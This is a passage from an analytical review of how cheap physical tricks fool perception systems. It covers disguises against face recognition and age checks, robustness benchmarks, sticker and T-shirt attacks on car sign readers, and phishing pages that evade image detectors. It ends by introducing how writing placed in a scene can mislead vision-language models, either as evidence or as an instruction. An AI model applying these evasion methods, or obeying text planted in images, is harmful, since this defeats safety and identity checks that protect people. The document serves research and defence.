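In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2025) asked six professional product designers to imagine wearable items that would defeat face recognition, without telling them what the technology could or could not do. The designers produced 120 ideas in a two-hour workshop. The researchers merged similar ideas and tested 50 in the lab in 2021. Of these, 19 defeated every combination of camera and software they used.

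Most of the make-up failed, possibly because it emphasised facial features instead of concealing them. Masks that left the eyes and the bridge of the nose visible also failed, while many of the cloths that covered the face succeeded. The cloths remove information that the software needs, much as the Marines' cardboard box did, and a guard who knew the wearer might not have recognised them either.

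The researchers then filmed 39 volunteers walking up to a camera, as at a controlled entrance, with and without disguises. They analysed the videos with 54 configurations of open-source software. For the 22 white participants, the best configuration identified everyone without a disguise but only 18 per cent of those wearing the most effective cloth. The researchers picked the best configuration separately for each disguise, so an operator using a single configuration would probably have done worse.

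In 2024 they ran newer models on the same videos, and the best model identified 76 per cent of the white participants in that cloth. This is a cleaner retest than any of the road or battlefield cases, because only the software changed. But a hat that shone light on the face still kept more than half of the white participants from being identified. There were only nine Indian and eight Nigerian participants, too few to conclude much about either group.

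Petrelli and colleagues used open-source software to protect the volunteers' privacy, and they acknowledge that commercial systems perform better. The success of these disguises in 2021 is therefore poor evidence about what would work on a police camera now.

### Masked faces at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit. In 2020, as masks became common during the pandemic, it tested how well 89 of these algorithms could match a masked face to an unmasked photo of the same person. NIST used more than six million existing photographs and drew the masks on digitally, as Sarridis and colleagues later did with stubble.

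The best algorithms failed to match about 0.3 per cent of bare faces and about 5 per cent of masked ones. Many others that did well on bare faces failed on 20 to 50 per cent of the masked ones. Later that year, NIST tested algorithms that developers had submitted since the start of the pandemic, and some had cut their errors on masked faces as much as tenfold.

People wore the masks to avoid infection, so this was not a test of deception. But someone hiding from a watchlist would also want the system to miss a true match. The results show that a large public test can include a cheap everyday object, and that developers can respond within months when the object becomes common. They also show the weakness of waiting until then to test it, since surgical masks existed long before 2020 and many algorithms that performed well in ordinary tests failed on masked faces.

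### Laboratories that build cheap fakes

In presentation attack testing, testers try to deceive the product. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, first published in 2017, describes how to run such tests and report the results. The testers make several kinds of fake, such as printed photos, videos on a screen and masks, and present each kind to the sensor many times. The error rate for each kind is the share of presentations that the product accepts as genuine.

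The standard calls for a separate rate for each kind of attack, so that a good average cannot hide a weakness to paper masks. It also requires the rate at which the product rejects genuine users, because a product could otherwise look secure just by turning people away. That figure is missing for the repair that Sarridis and colleagues tested.

Laboratories and certification schemes set the budgets and pass marks for tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3, which specifies neither. The US laboratory iBeta, for example, limits its testers at the first level to about $30 of materials and eight hours of work for each kind of fake. At the second level they may spend about $300 and take longer. The limits are meant to represent attackers with different resources, and the lower limits are close to what a determined teenager could manage.

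Biometrics is a clear counterexample to the claim that formal testing ignores low-tech tricks. Biometrics companies have paid laboratories for years to attack their products with cheap props, and Corby said that the age-check industry's certification scheme has "all kinds of crazy masks" in its lab. Biometrics companies had a strong commercial reason to start early, because a phone or bank login that opens for a printed photo is of little use.

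The tests still have gaps because testers mostly build the kinds of fakes they already know about. British users got past age checks with video game characters within days of the new rules in July 2025. Corby said providers fixed the problem as soon as they noticed it, but Cohney still occasionally got past checks with such characters that autumn.

Biometric testers have also traditionally worried about someone posing as another person, or presenting a fake in place of a live face. A child with drawn-on stubble is presenting their own live face, so a certificate for stopping masks and screens may be little evidence that a system can handle this disguise. *Facial Age Estimation* argued in 2025 that presentation attack detection for age estimation still needs accurate assessment.

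If none of 150 attempts with one kind of mask succeeds, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true success rate is below about 2 per cent. That may be enough for a bank login, where each failed attempt may lock the account. But if an age check attracts thousands of curious children and lets them retry without penalty, a success rate of 1 per cent would mean that some get through every day.

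A certificate also applies to the product as the laboratory received it. Corby said that one UK client had asked for many of the security controls to be removed, and "if you turn off the tech, it's not going to work". According to Lavoipierre, Australia does not require providers to be accredited and had set no minimum accuracy standard when its ban was about to begin. Children there may be trying to get past a weaker version of a product than the one that passed in the lab.

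## What robustness benchmarks measure and leave out

Outside biometrics, researchers have mostly tested image classifiers with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test images with a fixed scoring rule, rather than in laboratories that build cheap fakes. Anyone can run a new model on the same images and compare its score with earlier ones. Because the images are fixed, the designers have to decide in advance which changes to include, and few chose anything like a striped truck or a Santa beard.

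### Robust accuracy

The most widely used measure is robust accuracy under a bounded change. It is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly for every possible change in which no pixel value moves by more than a limit, ε (epsilon). Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. If xᵢ is one of N test images, yᵢ its correct label, f the model and δ the change, then

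robust accuracy = (1/N) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with max |δ| ≤ ε.

The requirement to cover every change makes this a strict test, because one harmful change is enough to count the image as a failure. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that this requirement also makes the exact figure impractical to compute. RobustBench is the main public leaderboard for these scores.

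Testers therefore search for a harmful change with a gradient attack, which uses the model's loss, a number that rises as the model gives less weight to the right label. The attack program calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then moves the value one small step that way. It pulls back any value that has passed the limit and repeats these steps on the altered image. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a testing framework, uses steps of about 2/255, a limit of 8/255 and 100 repetitions. A pixel value can reach the limit in four steps, and the program uses the other repetitions to search for a more harmful combination of changes.

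If the search produces a wrong label, the model has definitely failed on that image. If it doesn't, a better search might still succeed, so the published score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. To tighten the bound, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier attacks failed, and one of the four needs no gradients.

### How far paint exceeds the limit

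Painting a dark surface white could change a pixel's value from 0.1 to 0.9. That change of 0.8 is about 25 times the common limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RobustBench uses a limit of 4/255, and the change is about 50 times that. A model could score 100 per cent at either limit and still fail to recognise any of the striped trucks in Ukraine.

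Raising the limit to 0.8 would not solve this, because a limit of 0.5 already permits turning every image the same uniform grey. A model has to give all those grey images the same label, so with ten equally common categories its robust accuracy could not exceed 10 per cent. The limit applies equally to every pixel, whereas paint changes some pixels a great deal and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

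### The leaderboard in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with models not trained to resist attacks. The best robust accuracy was 75.28 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and 62.12 per cent on ImageNet at 4/255. Progress has been slow, since the CIFAR-10 record was already 66.56 per cent in March 2021 and the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

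Researchers still measure robustness using AutoAttack with perturbations limited to 8/255. In November 2026, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reported 50.45 per cent accuracy under this test on CIFAR-10 for a small network trained with a fast method.

This kind of robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs. The most robust ImageNet model classified 78.8 per cent of these correctly, compared with 91.0 per cent for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from differences in design and training data. Bunzel compared the 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found an average gap of 8.5 percentage points.

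### Corruptions, hard photographs and patches

Other benchmarks, such as ImageNet-C, drop the pixel limit but fix the kinds of image corruption and their strength. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes how ImageNet-C was made by applying common corruptions, including noise, fog and frost, to existing photographs. Nobody searches for the version that would harm a particular model, and the score is an average over all the kinds and strengths. *SwordBench* (2026) counts 19 corruptions at five levels of severity, but leaves out the fifth because it often obscures the object.

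An average score can be reasonable for weather, which isn't chosen to make a system fail, but it is a poor guide to deception because an attacker needs only one trick that works.

Researchers have since extended this approach to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests 11 of them in 133 settings: 42 corruptions at three strengths each, plus seven changes that are either on or off. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* that mild corruption sometimes raised a model's accuracy while making its answers less stable. A single accuracy figure can therefore be misleading even for the corruptions a benchmark covers.

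Other benchmarks use real photographs that models often misclassify. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered pictures that an older network misclassified. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its side. These photographs resemble the somersaulting Marines more than any computed change to an image does, because the object is real and only its presentation is unfamiliar. But the pictures are fixed, and no one in them is trying to deceive a camera.

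The largest models now do well on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The best model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) scored 92.6 per cent on the first and 88.2 per cent on the second. The pictures in ImageNet-A were chosen because a now-obsolete network misclassified them, so a high score shows that newer models no longer make most of those mistakes. Finding the mistakes that newer models do make would require collecting new pictures.

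Small models have improved less. The smallest model in *DINOv3* (2025) scored 87.0 per cent on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 50.9 per cent on ObjectNet's unusual ones, while a model about 40 times larger scored 90.3 and 78.6 per cent. The gap between the two models was about 3 points on ImageNet and 28 on ObjectNet. This matters for drones and cheap cameras, which may have to run small models.

In physical patch tests, researchers fix the size and position of a sticker or printed patch, compute the pattern on it, and photograph the result from several distances and angles. The pattern can range from black to white, so these tests allow changes as large as those made with paint. However, they cover only computed patterns, not everyday objects such as a cardboard box.

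### The case against small changes

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (July 2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that research on defences against small changes had little to do with security. They started from a broad definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it is a slightly altered copy of another input.

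Their next premise is that a claim about security needs a realistic account of what the attacker can do. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture heavily to get past a copyright filter. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, as long as it still carries the advertisement. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

Defence research assumed a far more restricted attacker. In well over fifty papers, the attacker received a random test image and could make only a small change to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. A subtle change might delay detection, but an attacker who couldn't manage one would use an obvious change instead. The cases in the earlier sections support this, since neither the truck painters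 nor the people with traffic cones tried to hide what they had done.

An attacker will also prefer the easiest method that works. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down is much easier than subtly altering it to confuse a driverless car, the example researchers had often used to justify their work. They added that cars would have to cope with pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs, and that many shops sold such shirts. Six years later, Jason Carr filmed Waymos stopping for one of these shirts.

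A model trained to resist small changes to an image need not resist large, obvious ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the best defence of the time, which no one had managed to break with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered the background and left the digit legible, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, in a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model. MNIST is a toy problem and the network is old, so the experiment is poor evidence about current models.

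An attacker may be able to fool a model just by showing it ordinary pictures until it gets one wrong, which the paper calls the test set attack. Many defences made this easier because they raised the error rate on unaltered images. To illustrate the attack, Gilmer and colleagues collected posts by people who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog, with objects including a traffic cone, a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These people presumably had no training in machine learning. Like the children's rumours about age checks, the posts don't show how often such attempts failed.

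The paper concludes that unless one knows what attackers can do, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security".

Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with part of this. He argued that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and use them against many models. A developer should therefore weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers will be present.

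Suppose attackers supply a share q of the inputs, and a defence loses c points of accuracy on ordinary inputs but gains r points under attack. The defence raises overall accuracy when q is greater than c/(c + r). In Bunzel's figures, the most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate on ordinary inputs than the best ordinary model. If that ordinary model gets nothing right under attack, r is 75.28 points, and the defence raises overall accuracy once attackers supply more than about 7 per cent of the inputs. For the ImageNet model, the threshold is about 16 per cent. These percentages count only attackers who make small computed changes. For a camera whose opponents use paint and costumes, q is close to zero, and the defence would have to help in some other way to justify the accuracy it loses.

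### A contest with no limit on the change

Two months later, researchers at Google and OpenAI, including Goodfellow, proposed a contest without the limit (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*). The task, telling birds from bicycles, was deliberately easy. Attackers could submit any image that a panel of people unanimously considered an obvious bird or an obvious bicycle. A model could decline to answer when it was unsure, but a single confident mistake would defeat it. To stop models from declining everything, the rules required them to answer correctly on at least 80 per cent of a set of ordinary pictures. The first model to go undefeated for 90 days would win half of the prize pool.

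These rules would have allowed low-tech deception. An attacker could have photographed a bicycle decorated with feathers, as long as everyone on the panel still saw a bicycle. But the organisers planned to accept attacks only from teams with an email address associated with a published research preprint. Anyone else, including the people who fooled Not Hotdog, would have had to write to the review board for permission first.

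The contest was to begin with a warm-up against three fixed sets of altered images. An ordinary network classified 92.2 per cent of rotated and shifted images correctly, but only 1.6 per cent in one of the sets with small computed changes. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an entry from December 2019 scored 100 per cent on every set, and in April 2020 the organisers were checking it and preparing to launch the full contest. The full contest apparently never launched. Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, updated in December 2025, shows no change to the contest's code since September 2020.

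The perfect score is weak evidence of general robustness. Brown and colleagues had predicted that the warm-up would attract defences that worked only against its particular attacks, which is why they planned an open contest. Nobody knows whether any model would have lasted 90 days in that contest.

A later competition, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), removed only part of the restriction. Contestants altered existing photographs without a fixed pixel limit, and people scored the results. The pictures had to keep their meaning and look good, so a crude change with a marker pen would have lost points.

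### Why researchers chose small changes

Researchers limited how much a test image could be altered because, if the change is small enough, the original label is still correct. A computer can then create and score any number of altered images without human help, and everyone can compare results. The bird-and-bicycle contest needed a panel of people for every attack, so it limited the number of attacks per day. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged this advantage of small changes and wrote that Goodfellow and others had introduced the bounded change as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder ones.

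*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, a 2023 review of the field by Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, found that a decade of work on restricted attackers and isolated models had achieved little for real systems. Evtimov and colleagues, working inside a company, had already written that no known defence gives guarantees against the attacks a deployed system is most likely to face.

Croce and colleagues call resistance to small changes "necessary but not sufficient". This is right for a system that must withstand everyone, including people who can compute an attack. A system may not need such resistance if its opponents can change only the scene in front of the camera.

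Worst-case measures can also cover changes that nobody has thought of, which no collection of props can do, if someone proves that a model withstands every change up to the limit. This could be useful where attackers can edit the image file, for example when they upload pictures to a website, although they could also make larger edits there. RobustBench scores are not proofs of this kind. Croce and colleagues left out provable lower bounds because these often greatly underestimate a model's robustness. Unproven results can greatly overestimate it, and by mid-2018 later attacks had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported.

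Another defence of the benchmarks is that no fixed set of images can represent an opponent who adapts. Evtimov and colleagues see this as a criticism, because testing against a benchmark means assuming that an attacker's abilities never change.

Gilmer and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in which whole families of changes are kept out of training and used only for testing. For example, a model trained on pictures with altered backgrounds would be tested on pictures with lines drawn across the object. This would measure how the model performs on unfamiliar kinds of changes but, like presentation attack testing, it would cover only what the testers had thought of.

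### Whether the benchmarks missed these cases

Faulting a test for missing something it was never meant to measure is unfair. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that their benchmark covers common damage and "not worst-case adversarial perturbations", and Croce and colleagues state their limits exactly. Readers of these definitions should not have expected a good score to predict how a car would respond to a T-shirt.

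The criticism is fairer when applied to what researchers claimed for the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich also wrote that ImageNet-C shows "which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications". Driving is such an application, and a car may encounter a bus with a picture of a person on it as well as fog. Many papers on small changes to inputs presented their defences as answers to serious security threats without examining a real system. A reader could reasonably have taken "robust" to mean robust against people trying to fool the model.

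Researchers could have foreseen at least some of these cases. Gilmer and colleagues described the road-sign shirt in 2018, using only a web search and some thought about what pedestrians wear. They could not turn that observation into a score that others could reproduce automatically, whereas anyone with a standard dataset could calculate robust accuracy at 8/255.

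## Why laboratory attacks and street tricks succeed in different places

A pattern that fools a model in the laboratory may have no effect on a car that uses a similar model. Since 2017, researchers have published stickers with computed patterns meant to hide road signs from these models. The press has covered the stickers as a threat to driverless cars, but most of the tests used the researchers' own models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three of these attacks on four models of car sold in the United States.

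### Thirty tests on four cars

Many new cars have a camera that reads road signs and shows them to the driver. The team borrowed or rented four such cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, it disclosed only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

All three attacks put computed stickers on a real sign so that a detector misses it. Car makers do not publish their models, so the team computed the stickers using two public detectors and tested them on the cars. This is a transfer attack, which works only if the public detector and the car's model share a weakness.

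The team put the signs on the roof of a car park and drove towards each one three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. They measured success at the system level, counting an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both, which made five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair against three attacks, each computed on two public detectors, gave 30 combinations.

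The stickers worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and had no effect in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer attacks in the three original papers. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9 per cent, produced one of the two successes.

Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign reader. The same attacks did not stop that car from reading speed limits.

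Each combination was tested in only three runs, so one that worked "every time" could have a true success rate as low as about 37 per cent, and one that always failed could have a rate as high as 63 per cent. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed in all 84 of their runs, so these stickers are very unlikely to work on most cars most of the time.

The cars read the clean signs correctly in every run, which rules out a faulty camera. The team did not test meaningless stickers of the same size, so the successful stickers may have worked by covering part of the sign rather than through their computed pattern. This is not very likely, because four other sets of stickers failed to hide the stop sign from the same car. Stored maps cannot explain the failed attacks, since no map would include a temporary sign on a car park roof.

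Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, including one they did not test, and a brand may use different cameras in different models. It is safer to treat the results as evidence about four particular cars.

### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why the attacks failed so often, the team held up a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars stored the sign and its position until they had passed the spot, whereas an ordinary tracker typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

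With this kind of memory, an attacker has to fool the car only once to make it see a false sign, but has to fool it at every moment when it could detect a real sign to keep that sign hidden.

Suppose the car has m chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each one independently with probability x. Hiding a sign then succeeds overall with probability xᵐ, and showing a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With ten chances, a hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each one succeeds overall only about 35 per cent of the time. A false sign that works only 10 per cent of the time at each one succeeds overall about 65 per cent of the time.

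Wang and colleagues use a version of these formulas that allows the success rate to vary with distance. This matters because some attacks are weak at certain distances. One of the three hid a stop sign in 88.9 per cent of video frames taken within 5 metres, but in only 3.1 per cent of those taken between 15 and 20 metres. Its average over all distances was 47.5 per cent. A car with memory would probably detect the sign where the attack is weak and remember it, so the formula gives a success rate of only 5.2 per cent, even against the model for which the team had computed the stickers.

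One of the original papers included both a hiding attack and a false-sign attack. Applied to measurements of these attacks on six other public models, the formulas give 12.4 per cent for hiding and 64.2 per cent for the false sign. The team did not test false signs on the four cars.

Assuming independence probably exaggerates the difference. Successive frames show almost the same picture, so an attack that works in one is likely to work in the next. If all ten moments always succeeded or failed together, hiding would succeed 90 per cent of the time and the false sign 10 per cent. The true figures should lie between these and the ones calculated by assuming independence.

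Memory also cannot fully explain the 28 failures. The one car without memory resisted all six sets of stickers tried on it, and the car that the stickers fooled had memory. The models in the cars may not share the weaknesses of the public detectors.

The low speed may also have helped the cars detect the sign. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, but only about two seconds at 30 mph. If the car has one independent chance per second to detect the sign, an attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time at each chance will hide it for the whole approach 25 per cent of the time at 5 mph and 81 per cent at 30 mph. The team chose 5 mph because it was the car park's speed limit. The stickers might do better on a real road, where cars travel faster.

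Engineers could make false signs less effective by requiring several detections before the software stores a sign. In the example with ten independent moments, requiring three detections would cut the false sign's success rate from 65 to about 7 per cent. But it would raise the hiding attack's success rate from 35 to about 93 per cent, because the car would also need to detect the real sign three times. Air-defence crews face a similar choice when they set a threshold for decoys.

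### What this suggests about the stop-sign shirt

Memory of this kind would make a false stop sign more likely to fool a car than its single-frame success rate suggests. This could help explain why Carr's T-shirt stopped Waymos while most of the computed stickers failed. The shirt would have needed to fool the car only once, while the stickers had to keep working until the car reached the sign.

This is only a suggestion, because none of the four cars was a Waymo and a robotaxi may store signs differently. The shirt also stayed in view, so the software could probably detect it repeatedly and did not need to store it. When Carr hid the shirt, a stopped car drove on. A car that stores a sign until it has passed the sign's location might have kept waiting, or it might have left because it had completed its stop.

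Another advantage of the shirt over the stickers is that it shows an ordinary stop sign. Any model that reads stop signs has learned to respond to that picture, so the trick does not depend on two models sharing an unusual weakness.

### Printed speed signs on a test track

An earlier experiment had much more success with computed signs. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tried to make a car read one speed limit as another. They worked for the car electronics company Harman and described their result as the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system.

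The team used classifiers it had trained to compute altered speed signs. It kept the changes in shades of grey so that a person might take them for wear or sun damage. Because the team expected fewer than 5 per cent of the designs to work on a real car, it made about 1,500 and screened them before printing any. It showed each design on a television screen, photographed it from different angles and distances, and ran the photographs through a second classifier. About 100 designs fooled that classifier from more than 90 per cent of the positions, and the team picked the final signs from these by hand.

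At a test track in the Negev desert, the team drove one car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40 per cent of the signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The team also counted a sign as successful if it made the system freeze for about a minute.

The 40 per cent figure excludes the roughly 1,400 designs that the screening removed, so it is not comparable with the 6.67 per cent on the four later cars. The aims also differed, as one was to make a car misread a sign and the other was to hide the sign from it. The effect of memory would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. The team tested a single unnamed car in 2019, so the result is weak evidence about cars on sale now.

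The experiment does show how much an attacker gains by making many candidates and keeping the ones that work. The children who share tricks for passing age checks do something similar without computation, but they have to think up each disguise and try it on the product itself.

### An unequal comparison

The evidence on street tricks was selected differently from the evidence on laboratory attacks, so these cases don't establish that street tricks work better. Wang and colleagues published every combination they tried, including 28 failures, whereas most public accounts of T-shirts and fake beards describe successes.

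A fair test would show the same cars a clean sign, a sign with computed stickers, a sign with meaningless stickers of the same size, and a person in a stop-sign shirt. The testers would set the number of runs in advance and report every run. The roof of a car park would be a large enough site, but no such comparison appears to be public.

### Blurred logos and missing names

These experiments do not show what attackers do when they have something to gain. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of this in the records of companies that criminals attack every day. The team included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton.

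Their most detailed evidence concerns phishing pages, which imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. Altering a web page is not low-tech deception as defined here, because a page is not a physical scene. But the security company's detector applied image classifiers to pictures of the pages, and the attackers had a financial reason to fool it.

In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages that imitated the most commonly targeted companies, and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that someone might have designed to mislead the software. Most of the others were out of distribution, for example because a company had a new logo.

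The tricks on the 100 pages were simple. Twenty-five pages showed the company's name in a different style, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped it and 16 left out the name. Others stretched the logo, put a pattern behind it or misspelled words such as "password". Some pages combined several of these tricks. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades, and none requires any calculation from a model.

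Another of the case studies explains why calculating an attack may be impractical. Someone who posts spam on Facebook has to get past checks for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual behaviour before a classifier judges the content. An attacker who sends thousands of test posts to estimate a gradient is likely to be caught by the automation check. Blocked attackers normally cannot tell which check stopped them, so they learn little about the classifier. The description comes from inside the company and gives no figures for how many attackers each check stops.

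A 2021 contest showed that simple tricks can still require expertise. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same to a person but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to build copies of the detectors and attack those. After seeing that the leading team needed only a few hundred queries, they relied instead on their knowledge of how web pages work. They used 320 queries over 42 days. One person working alone used 608 queries over 12 days.

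The contest is therefore evidence that attackers can succeed without using gradients, but it doesn't show that people without specialist knowledge can succeed. The winners knew a great deal about phishing and web pages, which is different from knowing about machine learning. Painting stripes on a truck requires less specialist knowledge of either kind.

### What missing evidence can prove

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* goes further than the paper's findings. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it unlikely that the phishing sample includes attacks computed from gradients, but write that they cannot be certain, because a computed change and a good guess can look alike. In a February 2023 talk, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

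They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This is weak evidence, since a journalist describing a fooled camera would probably use neither term.

A more serious problem is that people can report only the attacks they notice. Passers-by can see and photograph a traffic cone on a car's hood. If a car misreads an altered speed sign that looks sun-faded, the driver will probably blame the camera. An incident database would therefore contain many more cone attacks than signs altered with computed patterns, even if both were equally common.

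The phishing sample has a similar gap because it consists of pages the detector was uncertain about. An ideal computed attack would make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so the page would not have reached the analysts. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, so they could have missed computed changes too small to see.

Finding no computed pages among 100 means, with 95 per cent confidence, that they made up less than about 3 per cent of pages of this kind, assuming the researchers could recognise every one. If they could recognise only one in ten, the limit rises to about 30 per cent. Neither limit applies to pages that the detector confidently passed.

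Skilled attackers may also have reasons to keep their methods secret. An army that had computed a paint pattern for its trucks would not want the enemy to know, and a criminal with a reliable method would lose it by publishing. Apruzzese and colleagues call for better forensic methods to identify computed examples after an attack, so that finding none would be more informative.

The best argument that computed attacks are rare is Gilmer and colleagues' point that attackers prefer the easiest method that works, which for a phishing page may be a blurred logo. This argument does not depend on incident records. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that most of the effort goes not into the calculation but into building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious mark in common. This explains behaviour in 2022 well, but AI systems can now write much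 of such a tool, so building one probably takes less effort.

### Later evidence

Researchers have since drawn opposite conclusions from the same 100 pages. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites them as a sign that attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. The disagreement is mainly about what counts as adversarial. Under the broad definition that Gilmer and colleagues proposed, a page with a blurred logo does. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the phishers' tactics may differ from the techniques in computer-vision research. It also describes more than 9,000 pages as having evaded the detector, although the detector had flagged them as uncertain.

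Calculating and guessing are also less distinct than the debate suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could replace the gradient with random trials, by altering a file in many ways, keeping the version that does best and repeating. The gradient makes the search more efficient by showing which changes are worth trying. A company therefore cannot assume that attackers who do not compute gradients will miss the weaknesses a gradient would find.

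*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a paper on software that detects intruders in network traffic, repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it restates their observation at a later date and does not add a new search. It also argues that the most practical attacks on such software are changes made without any knowledge of the model, which supports its own case against expensive defences.

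None of this later work identifies a criminal or an army that used a computed pattern against a deployed system, or measures how many such attacks would have gone unnoticed.

### When resistance to computed attacks is worth its cost

Companies must decide what to defend against without knowing how common computed attacks are. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies should not yet pay for models that resist these attacks, because other measures are cheaper and robust models make more errors on ordinary inputs.

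Like Goodfellow, they weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack, but they also consider how much harm each kind of error does. If a normal model is right 95 per cent of the time and successful attacks make up 1 per cent of its inputs, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than one percentage point of accuracy, before counting the expense of training it.

This assumes that a successful attack does no more harm than an ordinary error. If it does ten times as much harm, the same reasoning allows a loss of about 8.7 points. For a car that misses a stop sign, the result depends heavily on how likely a crash is, which the example doesn't specify.

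Raff and colleagues also examined eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks, mostly from a list kept by the American research organisation MITRE. They excluded attacks carried out without machine learning, so the eight cannot show how common crude attacks are. Researchers carried out most of the eight and intended no harm.

The clearest crime among the eight was a fraud against a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. The fraudsters stole photographs of other people, animated them with AI to imitate a live person's responses, and obtained $77 million. Although they used machine learning, the published description does not mention them using the face recognition model to calculate their attack. Raff and colleagues argue that registering people in person or using another form of identification would have prevented the fraud without changing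 the model.

Raff and colleagues made an exception for an antivirus program from Cylance. They considered a more robust model one of the few workable remedies there, because anyone could buy the product and study it at home. Researchers had taken the program apart and found pieces of text that it treated as evidence of a harmless file. When they added that text to malware, the program let it through. The same reasoning applies more to a sign reader in a car that anyone can buy than to a robotaxi whose operator keeps the software to itself.

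They recommend robust models mainly for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, because their attackers have more money or more to gain. For everyone else, they expect computed attacks to eventually take the least effort, as companies close off the easier ways in.

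## Whether frontier models that see fall for simple physical tricks

Most of the perception systems in the earlier sections have one narrow job, such as finding people or reading road signs. Frontier models accept text and pictures, and can describe almost anything in a picture. They can also read, so someone may be able to mislead one just by writing on a piece of paper.

### How a model combines a picture with a request

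A vision-language model has three main parts, as Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues explain in *CHAI* (2025). A vision encoder, f_v, turns the picture into numbers, and a tokenizer, f_t, does the same for the user's request. A language model, f_l, then works on both sets of numbers together and writes the output:

output = f_l(f_v(picture), f_t(request))

The language model receives writing in the scene as part of the picture. *QuISE* (2026) distinguishes two ways this writing can mislead the model, which may treat it as evidence of what an object is or as an instruction.

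Both habits are usually helpful. But according to *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), an image doesn't show who put the writing there or whether they had any authority. A robotaxi has the same problem when an impostor holds up a stop sign. A car's sign reader recognises only certain signs, however, whereas a vision-language model can respond to any sentence it can read.

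### A label on an apple

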